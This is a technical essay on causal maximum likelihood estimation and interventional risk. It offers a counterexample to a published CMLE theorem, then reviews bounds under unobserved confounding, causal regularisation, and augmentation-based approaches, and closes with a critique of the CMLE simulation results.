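where J(ŷ) is the classifier's loss on the sampled sentence. Averaged over many samples, this lowers the probability of sentences with a high loss and raises that of sentences with a low one. The classifier need not be differentiable, since only its score enters the formula. However, a gradient based on one sentence is very noisy.

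Continuous outcomes are easier because one can write the outcome as a function of x, k and a noise variable that doesn't depend on the parameters. For example, the function might be a predicted blood pressure plus a normally distributed error. The gradient then passes through the function as it would through any other layer.

### Bayes' rule, Jensen's inequality and Theorem 2

Wang and colleagues derive the penalty from an upper bound on the interventional risk. As before, they sum the risk over the m conditions instead of averaging it. The part of this sum missing from the records is Σₜ p(T ≠ t) C(t).

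Under the interventional distribution every condition has probability 1/m, whatever the input. Bayes' rule then connects the generator to the classifier that it implies:

q(t | x, y) = q(y | x, t) / Σₛ q(y | x, s)

Let q̄(y | x) be the average of q(y | x, s) over all conditions s. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

−log q(y | x, t) = −log q(t | x, y) − log q̄(y | x) − log m

The proof replaces the implied classifier q(t | x, y) by the trained classifier c(t | x, y) and bounds the resulting mismatch by m(δ₂ − δ₁) log m, where δ₁ and δ₂ are numbers below and above every propensity. It then applies Jensen's inequality to the average outcome probability:

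−log q̄(y | x) ≤ (1/m) Σₛ −log q(y | x, s)

Theorem 2 of the CMLE paper states the result as

Σₜ E[L(X, t)] ≤ E[L(X, T)/δ₁ + Σₖ (p(k | X)/p(T | X)) · J(X, k)] + (1/δ₁ − 1/δ₂ − m + 1) log m

Here k runs over the conditions other than T, and J(x, k) is the classifier's average loss on outcomes generated for x under k. If this were true, a generator would have a low interventional risk whenever its loss on the records was low and the classifier could match its generated outcomes to their conditions.

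### A counterexample

A very small example shows that the theorem is false as stated. The calculation has no published source, so readers should repeat it before relying on it. The NeurIPS page for the paper by Wang and colleagues lists no correction.

Suppose a coin flip assigns one of two conditions, the input X is constant, and the outcome is 0 or 1. The outcome is 1 with probability 0.9 under the first condition and 0.1 under the second. Let the generator equal the truth. Its loss under either condition is

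−0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.325 nats

so the summed risk is 0.65. The classifier gives probability 0.9 to the first condition after a 1 and to the second after a 0, so its loss is also 0.325. Both propensities are 0.5, so we may take δ₁ = 0.49 and δ₂ = 0.51. The right side of the theorem is then

0.325/0.49 + 0.325 − 0.638 = 0.35

which is well below the risk it should bound. The last line of the proof in the appendix is a slightly different inequality, and its right side is lower still:

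| Quantity | Nats |
|---|---|
| Summed interventional risk | 0.65 |
| Upper bound in Theorem 2 | 0.35 |
| Upper bound in the last line of the proof | 0.31 |
| The same line with the error corrected | 1.19 |

One can make the inequality true in this case by choosing δ₁ and δ₂ further apart than necessary. With 0.4 and 0.6, the stated bound is 1.02. But the theorem allows any pair that encloses the propensities, and the failure is not peculiar to these numbers. If all propensities are equal, the generator and classifier are both exactly right, and δ₁ and δ₂ approach 1/m, then

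stated bound − risk → −(m − 1) · I(T; Y | X)

The mutual information I(T; Y | X) is positive whenever the condition has any effect on the outcome, so in a randomised trial the theorem fails for every treatment that has an effect.

With strong confounding, the stated bound is too loose to be useful. In the hospital where doctors follow their preference 90% of the time, δ₁ is at most 0.1 and δ₂ is at least 0.9, so the constant alone is at least 5.47 nats, compared with a summed risk of 1.20 in the earlier example.

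### The error in the proof

The error is in the step right after Jensen's inequality. An outcome drawn under condition t appears inside an average over all conditions s, so it must be scored under every condition, but the proof includes only its score under t.

In the coin-flip example, a 1 drawn under the first condition has a loss of 0.105 under that condition and 2.303 under the other. The average is 1.204, and subtracting log 2 gives 0.51. By symmetry, the other outcomes give the same value. Using 0.325 in place of 1.204, as the proof does, gives −0.37. This is meant to be an upper bound on a quantity that is exactly zero here, because both outcomes have an overall probability of one half.

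When the propensities are equal and the generator is correct, the omitted amount is a weighted sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the outcome distributions under different conditions. It is zero if the condition has no effect and grows as the effect gets stronger. The penalty encourages generated outcomes that differ clearly between conditions, and the omitted amount is largest when they do.

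Keeping the cross terms gives a valid bound of 1.19 in this example, nearly twice the risk. But the corrected bound would not justify the training loss. Its cross terms are smaller when each condition assigns a reasonably high probability to the other conditions' outcomes, so minimising them would make the conditions more alike, whereas the classifier penalty makes them less alike.

### True outcomes and generated outcomes

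The proof has a second problem, which would remain even if the cross terms were restored. The interventional risk averages the loss over true outcomes, but the penalty uses outcomes sampled from the generator. Wang and colleagues treat the two as if they had the same distribution, which is correct only when the generator's distribution matches the true one.

If we used true outcomes throughout, the mismatch between the implied classifier and the trained one could be arbitrarily large. In the coin-flip example, suppose a generator gets the conditions backwards and assigns probability 0.01 to a 1 under the first condition and 0.99 under the second. Its summed risk is 8.29, but the corrected bound gives only 6.11.

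The penalty would also have no effect on training if it used true outcomes. The classifier's average loss on the true outcomes of condition k does not depend on the generator, so its gradient with respect to the generator is zero. The penalty changes the generator only because it is computed on outcomes that the generator produces.

### What the penalty does

The loss is still usable without the theorem. For a given distribution of the drawn conditions k, the entropy of k given x minus the classifier's average loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between k and the generated outcome. Reducing the loss raises this bound, so training favours generators whose outcomes depend on the condition in ways the classifier can recognise.

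This could correct a weakness of ordinary training. With limited data, the generator may largely ignore the token that marks the condition and write much the same sentence for every label, which the classifier penalises directly. On the language task, people found that the sentences matched their intended labels more often than after ordinary training on the same data.

With unlimited data, however, the penalty moves the generator away from the truth. In the coin-flip example, ordinary training finds the correct probability of 0.9. A penalty with α = 0.1 raises the best value to 0.917, and α = 0.5 raises it to 0.951. Typical outcomes are easier to classify than unusual ones, so the generator exaggerates the effect of the condition and produces too few of the unusual outcomes, which make up a tenth of real cases.

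The derivation is little help in choosing α. Wang and colleagues relate α to (m − 1)δ₁²/δ₂, which depends on unknown propensities. This expression also uses the smallest possible value of the ratio p(k | x)/p(t | x), but an upper bound needs the largest. If all propensities were equal, the expression would equal about 0.67 for three conditions and 0.5 for two. The experiments set α to 0.1 for inference, which had three labels, and to 0.0001 for captions, which had two.

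In the coin-flip example, α = 0.0001 would move the probability of 0.9 by only 0.00002. The penalty may act quite differently on a caption, which has many words, but with a weight this small it is unclear how much of any improvement comes from the classifier.

One simplification in the method seems to improve it. The theorem multiplies the classifier's loss by p(k | x)/p(t | x), and the training loss treats this ratio as constant. Wang and colleagues justify this by expecting the ratio to be near one in most cases, and they advise estimating it if the data are highly biased. But the derivation in their appendix doesn't contain the ratio. Among young patients at the hospital, 90% had surgery, so 90% of their outcomes under the drug are missing. Without the ratio, the penalty for the drug has a weight of 0.9 among these patients, matching the share of missing outcomes. With the ratio, the weight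 would be 0.9 × 0.1/0.9 = 0.1, and the penalty would mostly concern surgery, whose outcomes are already common in the records.

### How the classifier passes on its bias

A classifier fitted to the records reflects the doctors' habits as well as the outcomes, but the Bayes' rule derivation calls for an interventional one. Using the earlier recovery rates for young patients, 80% after surgery and 90% after the drug, the two classifiers lead to quite different penalties:

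| Generated outcome for a young patient | Penalty with the classifier fitted to the records | Penalty with the interventional classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Drug, recovered | 2.20 | 0.64 |
| Drug, not recovered | 2.94 | 1.10 |
| Surgery, recovered | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Surgery, not recovered | 0.05 | 0.41 |

Only the difference in penalty between a treatment's two outcomes affects the generator. With the interventional classifier, the penalty pushes drug patients towards recovery with a strength of 0.46 and surgery patients away from it with a strength of 0.35. With the classifier fitted to the records, these strengths are 0.75 and 0.06. Each classifier is exactly right for its own distribution, but the second puts nearly all of the exaggeration on the drug, which doctors rarely chose for young patients. If doctors' choices depended so strongly on age that the classifier predicted the treatment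 from age alone, the penalty would be the same for every outcome and the generator would learn nothing from it.

Inverse propensity weights would remove this bias from the classifier, but CMLE was designed to avoid them.

A real classifier may also rely on shortcuts in the outcome itself. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the premise is that regular television viewing typically begins between ages two and three, and the hypothesis is that viewing and consumption begin at about the same time. The hypothesis contradicts the premise but sounds like common knowledge, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a widely used language model, classified it as entailed. Explicit CMLE also uses a conventionally fine-tuned RoBERTa as its classifier for this task. A generator asked for an entailed hypothesis could therefore get a low penalty for a plausible statement that contradicts the premise, and training would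 make such statements more common.

The captioning classifier could learn a different shortcut. It distinguishes captions written by people from captions with a false object, which Wang and colleagues made by masking one object word and having the language model BERT fill the gap. The classifier can do this by checking the picture, but it might also learn which words BERT tends to insert. The generator would then learn to avoid those words, whether or not the objects were in the picture. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that artifacts in the synthetic captions may affect the models trained on them.

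In the natural language inference experiments, the same RoBERTa classifier is also used to filter the generated hypotheses before they train a new model, and to provide one of the two measures of their quality. On the SNLI dataset, it recovered the intended label for 95.2% of Explicit CMLE's hypotheses, compared with 70.8% for human judges. Explicit CMLE scored 6.7 points higher than Implicit CMLE on the classifier's measure but only 1.2 points higher on the human one, which suggests that much of the additional training went into producing hypotheses that the classifier would label as intended.

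## Bounds when a confounder is not recorded

Both CMLE bounds assume strong ignorability, so neither holds if doctors choose treatments partly for reasons not recorded in X. No matter how many records there are, several causal models can fit them perfectly yet predict different effects of an intervention. A bound on the interventional risk then requires another assumption, such as one about the strength or form of the confounding.

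### Two hospitals with the same records

Suppose two hospitals each operate on half their patients and give the rest the drug. The first hospital decides by tossing a coin. At the second, a surgeon operates on the robust half and gives the frail half the drug, but doesn't record who was frail. Only 10% of the frail patients would recover if they had surgery.

| | Coin toss | Selective surgeon |
|---|---|---|
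| Patients who have surgery | 50% | 50% |
| Recovery among surgery patients | 80% | 80% |
| Recovery among drug patients | 50% | 50% |
| Recovery if everyone had surgery | 80% | 45% |

The records contain only the quantities in the first three rows, which are the same at both hospitals. Maximum likelihood therefore fits the same model to both, and that model predicts 80% recovery after surgery. If everyone had surgery, its average loss would be 0.50 nats at the first hospital and 0.99 at the second.

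Using a more flexible network doesn't distinguish the hospitals either. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Kevin Xia, Kai-Zhan Lee, Yoshua Bengio and Elias Bareinboim, 2021) studies neural causal models, which are structural causal models whose functions are neural networks. It proves that, for variables with finitely many values, some neural causal model matches any given structural causal model on all observational, interventional and counterfactual distributions. But the same flexibility lets other neural causal models match only the observational distribution, so except in a negligible set of cases, a perfect fit to the records doesn't guarantee correct interventional distributions. That requires outside information, such as a causal graph, and even the correct graph is not enough if its only variables are the treatment, the outcome and a hidden common cause of both.

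### The range that the records allow

The records do rule out some answers. Ilse, Forré and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Interventional and Observational Data Using Causal Reductions*, derive the possible range by replacing all the hidden confounders with a single variable that has one value per treatment. Write Z for the hidden confounders, however many there are:

1. Let W be the treatment that the doctors would choose for a patient. In the records, T is simply a copy of W.
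2. Rewrite p(z) p(w | z) as p(w) p(z | w), which describes the same patients in a different order.
3. Average over Z among patients with the same W, which gives p(y | t, w) = Σ_z p(z | w) p(y | t, z).

An intervention on T doesn't change W, so

p(y | do(t)) = Σ_w p(w) p(y | t, w) = p(t, y) + Σ_{w≠t} p(w) p(y | t, w)

The term p(t, y) covers the patients who received t anyway, and we can read it off the records. The remaining sum covers everyone else. Their outcomes under t are missing, but each p(y | t, w) is a probability between 0 and 1, and the weights p(w) add up to 1 − p(t). Therefore

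p(t, y) ≤ p(y | do(t)) ≤ p(t, y) + 1 − p(t)

Ilse and colleagues credit Charles Manski and Daniel Nagin (1998) with the version for two treatments and two outcomes. The bound requires no assumption about the confounders, but it does require that the outcome not affect the treatment.

For surgery at either hospital, p(t) = 0.5 and p(y | t) = 0.8, so p(t, y) = 0.4 and the range runs from 0.4 to 0.9. The value would be 0.4 if none of the drug patients would have recovered after surgery, and 0.9 if all of them would have. Every value in between is also possible, so no analysis of the same records could narrow the range.

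The width of the range is 1 − p(t), however many records there are. For the drug, the range is 0.25 to 0.75, so surgery could be from 35 points worse than the drug to 65 points better. With two treatments, the range for this difference is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so the records cannot show which treatment is better without further assumptions.

Recording some of the confounders does not narrow the range for the whole population. The same formula holds within each group of patients with the same X, so the range is narrow for groups that nearly always receive t and wider for other groups. Averaging the limits over X gives exactly the original range.

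For a continuous treatment such as a dose, each exact value has probability zero and the bound says nothing. Stronger assumptions bring back some information. If all relations are linear and all variables normally distributed, Ilse and colleagues prove an exact relation between the two distributions, which for a single treatment and outcome is

interventional variance = observational variance + (causal slope − fitted slope)² · Var(T)

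Both variances here are variances of the outcome at a given dose. In the linear example from the minimax argument, with causal slope 1, fitted slope 1.5 and a predictor of variance 2, this gives 1 = 0.5 + 0.25 × 2. So a trial that gave everyone the same dose and measured the variance of the outcomes would reveal the size of the error in the slope, but not its sign.

The discrete bound can also improve the estimate from a small trial. If ten patients are randomly assigned to surgery and all ten recover, the trial's estimate is 100%, but the bound from large hospital records would cap it at 90%. The records help most with a new drug that nobody in them has taken, because they then give the recovery rate without the drug. The trial can omit an untreated group, provided its patients resemble those in the records and nobody needs to separate the drug's effect from a placebo effect.

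For continuous variables, Ilse and colleagues also trained a flexible model jointly on trial data and confounded records. In 12 of 15 simulated datasets, adding 1,000 records to 100 trial samples helped at least as much as doubling the number of trial samples. In one dataset, however, adding the records made the model perform about as badly as one trained on 30 trial samples. The researchers don't know whether the gains came from real constraints between the two distributions or from the records regularising the model.

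### Training a predictor on a range

A model trained by maximum likelihood needs a target distribution, and a range of recovery rates supplies many. A cautious choice is to minimise the highest loss that any rate in the range could cause. For a prediction q and a true rate r, the expected loss is

−r log q − (1 − r) log(1 − q)

This is linear in r, so its maximum over the range is at one of the two ends. Training only has to compute the loss at both ends and minimise the larger one.

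The result may be surprising. Whenever the range includes one half, the best prediction by this standard is 0.5, because it has the same loss at every rate. A user could instead minimise the worst-case regret, which is the gap between the model's loss and the loss of someone who knew the true rate. For the range from 0.4 to 0.9, that gives a prediction of about 0.67:

| Prediction for surgery | Loss if the true rate is 0.4 | Loss if the true rate is 0.9 |
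|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (ordinary training) | 1.05 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 (lowest worst-case loss) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.67 (lowest worst-case regret) | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| The true rate | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Regret seems the better standard here, because a prediction of 0.5 mostly reflects how hard a 50-50 outcome is to predict and ignores that the range lies mainly above one half. The choice of standard hardly matters for patients who nearly always have surgery, because their range is narrow. If 95% of them have surgery and 80% of those recover, the true recovery rate with surgery is between 0.76 and 0.81.

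A model could also report the whole range and leave the decision to its user. This is probably the most honest output to give a doctor, but it is of little use in a captioning system, which has to choose the next word.

### Searching for the extremes with neural networks

For larger causal graphs, there may be no known formula for the range. Xia and colleagues propose estimating it with a search instead. The search trains two neural causal models with the same graph, maximizing the effect of interest in one and minimizing it in the other while requiring both to reproduce the observational distribution. If the two resulting values are equal, the graph and the data determine the effect. Otherwise, the values estimate the ends of the range. For surgery at the two hospitals, a successful search would return 0.4 and 0.9.

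Like the formula, this approach depends on the graph, but it also depends on how well the training works. If gradient descent stops before it reaches an extreme, the reported range is too narrow and may exclude the true value. If the models fit the records only roughly, the range can be too wide. Anyone who checks the algebra can see an error in a hand-derived formula, but a failed search is harder to detect because its result looks much like a narrow range found by a successful one.

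*A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (2026), described earlier, collects different explanations of the same data instead of seeking the two most extreme ones. This is more practical for images because there is no single way to rank them from lowest to highest. But the spread among the candidates is a bound only if they include the extremes. Networks with the same architecture and training procedure may learn similar explanations, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are correct, even though disagreement is good evidence of uncertainty.

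### Worst-case training with limited confounding

The range for surgery is wide because it places no limit on the effect of hidden factors. In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) assume such a limit and train the model for the worst case within that limit.

Their method comes from a related problem, in which a model should work well for every subpopulation above a certain size, even if nobody knows in advance who belongs to it. Let L(v) be the model's expected loss for input v, and let α be the smallest share of the population that a subpopulation may have. The highest average loss over all such subpopulations is

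min over η of { η + (1/α) · E[max(L(V) − η, 0)] }

In effect, this is the average loss over the worst-off fraction α of the inputs.

In the hospital where doctors follow their preference 90% of the time, the input v is a pair of age and treatment. Common pairs have a loss of 0.2 and make up 90% of the records, and rare pairs have a loss of 1.0. For α = 0.2, the worst-off fifth consists of all the rare pairs and an equal number of common ones, so the worst-case loss is 0.60. This equals the interventional risk, and we found it without using propensity weights. In general, the worst case covers the interventional distribution if α is at most m times the smallest propensity, because no pair then needs a weight above 1/α.

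To allow for a hidden confounder C, Duchi and colleagues assume that knowing C would change the expected loss for any input by at most δ:

|E[loss | V] − E[loss | V, C]| ≤ δ

The worst-case loss can then rise by at most δ. If hidden frailty could change the expected loss by up to 0.1 nats, the hospital's worst-case loss could rise from 0.60 to at most 0.70. However, α must now also be small enough for the propensities given the hidden factor. The selective surgeon never operates on frail patients, so no positive α works for that hospital, however small δ is.

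Estimating L(v) is difficult when each input occurs only once, because a high loss may be due to chance. Duchi and colleagues assume that the expected loss changes smoothly from one input to the next, and let the training procedure spread losses between similar inputs before identifying the worst-off group. A larger δ penalizes this spreading more heavily, since hidden factors could then explain why similar inputs have different losses. With unlimited δ there is no spreading, and training concentrates on the individual records with the highest losses, including those whose losses are high only because of noise.

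In one of their simulations, a line through the origin has to fit a noisy majority, for which y rises with x, and a noiseless 15% minority, for which y falls with x. Ordinary training, at one extreme, gives a slope of 1, with an average absolute error of 0.80 for the majority and 1.00 for the minority. Training on the worst individual losses, at the other extreme, mostly selects noisy records from the majority, so it misses the minority too. Worst-case training with smoothing gives a slope near zero, which treats the two groups about equally.

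In a second simulation, the researchers added a hidden confounder. Raising the assumed δ lowered the worst-case loss as the confounder's actual influence increased, and ordinary training did worse. This is encouraging, but the researchers could compare values of δ because they had generated the data. A hospital can't estimate δ from its records, since δ compares patients whom the records don't distinguish. The hospital can only ask an expert for a plausible limit, or report how the model changes as δ grows.

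### Confounding that resembles overfitting

Another approach makes an assumption about the form of the confounding instead of its strength. Janzing (2019), in *Causal Regularization*, considers a linear outcome Y = aᵀV + E, where a contains the causal coefficients of the predictors V. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the predictors, least squares gives

fitted coefficients = a + Σ⁻¹ Cov(V, E)

In a small unconfounded dataset, the measured covariance between V and E differs from zero by chance, which causes overfitting. If V and E have a hidden common cause, the covariance is nonzero even with unlimited data, and the result is confounding. The error term has the same formula in both cases, so a penalty that reduces the error in one case may also reduce it in the other.

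Janzing makes the analogy exact with a special model of confounding, in which many independent, normally distributed hidden sources influence both the predictors and E, with randomly drawn coefficients. The number of hidden sources then corresponds to the number of records. With unlimited data, the errors for 30 predictors that depend on 50 hidden sources can have the same distribution as the errors for 30 unconfounded predictors with 50 records.

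Ridge regression, a standard remedy for overfitting, adds λ times the squared length of the coefficient vector to the squared error. Practitioners usually choose λ by cross-validation, which tests each value on held-out records. As with α in Implicit CMLE, cross-validation tends to select too small a penalty, and with unlimited data it selects zero.

Janzing's algorithm, ConCorr, therefore estimates the strength of the confounding from the fitted coefficients. In his model, confounding mostly inflates the coefficients in directions where the predictors vary little. The algorithm measures how concentrated the coefficient vector is in those directions, infers what share of its squared length is due to confounding, and increases λ until the squared length has shrunk by that share.

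He compared ConCorr with cross-validation on simulated data with 30 predictors and 1,000 records. A run counted as a success if the method clearly beat both least squares and a model with all coefficients set to zero, and as a failure if it was clearly worse than either. With ridge regression, ConCorr succeeded in 69% of runs and failed in 8%, while cross-validation succeeded in 8% and failed in 56%.

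The simulations follow the assumed model, so they mainly confirm that the algorithm works when its assumption holds. The two tests on real data are smaller. In one, a light sensor measured the brightness of a nine-pixel image. A random voltage controlled two lamps, one affecting the image and the other the sensor. With the voltage left out of the data, ConCorr clearly improved the coefficients in three of the nine cases where improvement was possible and made none worse. In the other test, Janzing predicted the taste of red wine from its ingredients but left out alcohol. The relative error fell from about 0.8 to 0.45 with ridge regression. This test treats the regression that includes alcohol as the causal truth, which is open to doubt.

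### A learning-theory bound for interventions

Janzing also gives a bound for nonlinear models. Ordinary learning theory bounds the error on new data by the error on the training data plus a term for the richness of the model class. His theorem does the same for the step from observational to interventional loss. The hidden sources may influence V in any way, but their influence on Y must be linear and added to the effect of V. With a correction explained below, the bound is

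interventional loss ≤ observational loss + 2b √(κ s k / ℓ)

Here ℓ is the number of hidden sources, and s is the variance they contribute to Y. b is an upper bound on the root-mean-square distance between the model and the causal function, and k − 1 is the number of independent directions in which functions in the model class can correlate with the sources. For any κ > 1, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − exp(k(1 − κ + ln κ)/2).

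The published formula lacks the factor of 2, apparently because the proof drops it when expanding a square. For example, with a single source H of variance 1, V = H, Y = V + H and a model that always predicts zero, the observational loss is 4 and the interventional loss is 2, but the lemma behind the theorem gives a difference of 1 instead of 2.

With b = s = 1, k = 10 and κ = 3, the extra loss for 1,000 hidden sources is at most 0.35 with a probability of about 99%. For ten sources the formula gives a bound of 3.5, which is useless because the extra loss can never exceed 2b√s = 2.

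The probability is over a random draw of the sources' effects on Y. The bound assumes that these effects are unrelated to the directions the model can express, so that a simple model can't fit most of the confounding, which then acts as noise. This is plausible for many small influences, but not for one strong factor such as frailty. A deep network may also be flexible enough to correlate with every source, which makes k larger than ℓ and the bound uninformative. Janzing says the bound is mainly of qualitative interest, because nobody observes ℓ, b or the correlations that determine k.

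### When a causal model needs a stronger penalty

Janzing conjectured that causal learning generally needs stronger regularisation than prediction does. In *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022) worked out when this is true for a linear model with normally distributed variables. For their main results, they also assume that the predictors are uncorrelated and have variance 1.

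Call the causal coefficients a and the error due to confounding g, so that least squares with unlimited data finds a + g. Their measure of confounding strength is

ζ = ⟨g, a + g⟩ / ‖a + g‖²

With unlimited data, ridge regression simply divides the least-squares coefficients by 1 + λ. The multiple of a + g that lies closest to a is (1 − ζ)(a + g), so the best penalty satisfies 1/(1 + λ) = 1 − ζ, which gives

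λ = ζ / (1 − ζ)

In the linear example above, the causal slope is 1 and the fitted slope is 1.5, so ζ is one third. After the predictor is rescaled to variance 1, a penalty of 0.5 shrinks the fitted slope by a third and recovers the causal slope, whereas the best penalty for prediction would be zero.

If the hidden cause lowered the outcome instead of raising it, the fitted slope would be 0.5. Then ζ would be −1 and the best penalty would be −0.5, which doubles the slope. Shrinking the slope would move it further from the true effect, because the confounding makes the effect look too small.

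Vankadara and colleagues extend this to datasets in which the number of predictors d grows in proportion to the number of records n:

| Confounding strength | Best penalty for a causal model |
|---|---|
| ζ < 0 | Smaller than for prediction, possibly zero or negative |
| ζ = 0 | Same as for prediction |
| 0 < ζ < 1 | Larger than for prediction |
| ζ ≥ 1 | Infinite, so that all coefficients are zero |

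In the last case, a model that does not use the records does better than one trained on them with any finite penalty.

Models that fit their training data exactly, including the noise, can still predict well, and these results also settle whether they can be good causal models. For causal learning, Vankadara and colleagues prove that some positive penalty is always better than none if ζ > 0. If ζ < 0, having no penalty can be at least as good, but only if the causal signal exceeds the statistical signal by a large enough margin. The required margin is twice the noise variance when there are twice as many records as predictors, and it grows without limit as the two numbers approach each other.

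Janzing's conjecture therefore needs a condition, and the principle of independent causal mechanisms is sufficient. Under this principle, a and g are unrelated, so they are nearly perpendicular when there are many predictors. The fitted vector a + g is then longer than a, so shrinking it helps. The principle is reasonable for a large set of physical measurements, but perhaps less so for medical treatments, which doctors choose because they expect certain effects.

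The problem of the two hospitals also affects the penalty. Causal models with the same observational distribution can have different values of ζ, so calculating the best λ requires knowing ζ, which the records don't determine. ConCorr estimates ζ from the directions in which the predictors vary little. It cannot do this in the uncorrelated case that Vankadara and colleagues analyse, because the predictors vary equally in every direction.

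### Data augmentation as an intervention

Practitioners often know of changes to an input that do not affect the correct output. For example, brightening a photograph of a cow does not change its correct label. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (2025) treats such changes as interventions on the input. Augmentation adds changed copies of the training examples with their original labels. If the changes have no effect on the outcome, the enlarged dataset resembles one from an experiment that set brightness at random, and a hidden cause of both brightness and label has less influence.

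We can see why this works in the linear model Y = aᵀV + E. Let r = Cov(V, E) be the confounding, and add independent noise with covariance N to the predictors, only in directions that do not affect Y. The error in the fitted coefficients changes from Σ⁻¹r to (Σ + N)⁻¹r. The part of the interventional loss that this error causes cannot increase, because

rᵀ(Σ + N)⁻¹ Σ (Σ + N)⁻¹ r ≤ rᵀ(Σ + N)⁻¹ r ≤ rᵀΣ⁻¹ r

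For example, let V₁ := H + ε₁, V₂ := H + ε₂ and Y := V₁ + H, where H is hidden and H, ε₁ and ε₂ are independent with variance 1. The causal coefficients of V₁ and V₂ are 1 and 0, but least squares gives 1.33 and 0.33. Augmenting the data with very strong noise on V₂ changes these estimates to 1.50 and 0. The extra interventional loss falls from 0.67 to 0.50, so the model as a whole improves. However, the coefficient of V₁ moves further from its true value, because V₂ had carried some information about H. The augmentation is therefore harmful when the goal is to estimate the effect of V₁ itself.

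The 2025 paper relates augmentation to instrumental variables, which are sources of variation in a treatment that are unrelated to the hidden confounder and affect the outcome only through the treatment. The random brightness change meets both conditions, but it can't identify a causal effect in the usual way because it is designed not to change the outcome. The paper therefore adds a regularised form of instrumental-variable regression that approximates the worst-case choice of augmentation. It reports better causal estimates than with plain augmentation in a linear simulation, and it also includes experiments on real data.

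The guarantee here depends on knowing an invariance, which is often easier to defend than a guess about δ or ζ. The invariance still has to hold for the particular task. A photograph of a cow still shows a cow after a 180-degree rotation, but a handwritten 6 becomes a 9.

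## Simulations in which the right answer is known

In a simulation, an experimenter can check a bound on the interventional risk, which a hospital cannot do with its own records. The experimenter writes the assignment for every variable, so the same program can produce each input's outcome under every condition. Averaging a model's loss over those outcomes gives the interventional risk directly.

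The experimenter also chooses the causal graph. If no unrecorded variable in the program affects both T and Y, ignorability holds by construction, so a good result doesn't show that ignorability holds for photographs and captions. *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026) describes an argument by Audrey Poinsot and colleagues that simulations remain necessary because they let researchers vary one assumption at a time, provided the researchers state their design choices and stress-test them.

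### The CMLE simulation

Wang and colleagues compared CMLE with ordinary training on data from this program:

1. Draw 100 inputs x₁, …, x₁₀₀ independently from a standard normal distribution.
2. Compute the score s = (x₁ − 0.5) + (x₂ − 0.5)² + 2 + x₃² − 1/3 − 2 sin(2x₄) + e^(−x₅) − e^(−1) − 1. Assign condition 1 if s is at most 4, condition 2 if it is between 4 and 5, and condition 3 if it is above 5.
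3. Draw a two-dimensional outcome from a normal distribution with variance 1 and means

μ₁ = e^(−x₁) + x₂² + x₃ + log(t + x₆²) + e^(t + x₇)

μ₂ = 1[x₄ > 0] + cos(x₅) + log(t + x₈²) + sin(t + x₉)

The printed formula omits t from the second logarithm, apparently by mistake. The first five inputs are the confounders, the next four affect only the outcome, and the other 91 affect neither the treatment nor the outcome.

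The models are small feed-forward networks that predict the outcome from the inputs and the condition. They were trained on 10,000 examples with squared error, equivalent to maximum likelihood for normal noise of fixed variance. One test set was generated by the same program as the training data, and another contains the true outcomes under conditions that the inputs did not receive. Three shifted test sets change only the rule for choosing the condition. The first draws it uniformly. The second computes the score from x₆ to x₁₀ instead of x₁ to x₅, and the third uses the confounders' total contribution to the two outcome means as the score, as a doctor might choose a treatment based on prognosis.

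The table gives the mean squared error over ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Test set | MLE | Implicit CMLE | Explicit CMLE | Explicit CMLE, ideal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule as in training | 3.63 ± 0.20 | 3.57 ± 0.17 | 3.45 ± 0.29 | 3.28 ± 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | 5.25 ± 0.40 | 5.11 ± 0.38 | 4.77 ± 0.38 | 4.61 ± 0.42 |
| Shifted 1: uniform | 4.52 ± 0.28 | 4.46 ± 0.37 | 4.31 ± 0.32 | 3.98 ± 0.36 |
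| Shifted 2: other inputs | 7.25 ± 0.56 | 7.17 ± 0.56 | 6.94 ± 0.73 | 6.39 ± 0.68 |
| Shifted 3: prognosis | 4.51 ± 0.33 | 4.35 ± 0.36 | 4.15 ± 0.40 | 3.91 ± 0.44 |

The first shifted set is a sample from the interventional distribution, although Wang and colleagues list it as out-of-distribution data, so its row estimates the quantity that CMLE is meant to minimise. We can check this row against a weighted average of the two above it, in which counterfactual losses carry two thirds of the weight. The average is (3.63 + 2 × 5.25)/3 = 4.71 for MLE, reasonably close to the measured 4.52, and 4.33 for Explicit CMLE, compared with a measured 4.31.

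The last column uses a classifier trained on the interventional distribution. Training it requires data with randomly assigned conditions, and a practitioner who had such data could train the predictor on them directly. The table does not include that comparison.

### How much of the gain is causal?

Implicit CMLE has a lower average error than MLE on all five sets, but each gain is smaller than the spread between runs. If we treat the runs of the two methods as independent, the clearest gain, 0.16 on the third shifted set, is about one standard error, so the results are compatible with no improvement.

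Explicit CMLE does better. Its gain of 0.48 on the counterfactual set is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its gain on the interventional set is only 0.21, about 1.6 standard errors.

Explicit CMLE also reduces the error on the ordinary test set from 3.63 to 3.45, the same 5% reduction as on the interventional set. Merely shifting training emphasis from common cases to rare ones should not improve predictions on the common ones. The extra loss more likely acts as a general regulariser, which would be useful for a network with 91 irrelevant inputs. The larger reduction on the counterfactual set, 9%, may also reflect a causal benefit. An MLE baseline with stronger weight decay would help to separate the two effects.

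We also cannot tell whether the distance penalty contributed to Implicit CMLE's small gain, because the loss weights each example by n/nₜ, and this is the only CMLE experiment in which those weights matter. By a rough numerical estimate, 60% of the inputs receive condition 1, 10% condition 2 and 30% condition 3, so an example with condition 2 counts about six times as much as one with condition 1. A run with these weights and no penalty would have shown how much of the gain came from the weights alone.

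Wang and colleagues did not compare CMLE with propensity weighting either, but the standard version would not have helped here. The condition is a fixed function of x₁ to x₅, so every example received its condition with probability 1. All the inverse propensity weights are therefore equal, and weighted training is the same as MLE. The simulation also violates overlap, which both CMLE theorems assume. A network can still predict the missing outcomes, because the confounders contribute the same amount under every condition and the network may learn to add the parts correctly. If surgery instead helped young patients and harmed old ones, a network could not learn this from hospital records in which patients' characteristics fully determined their treatment.

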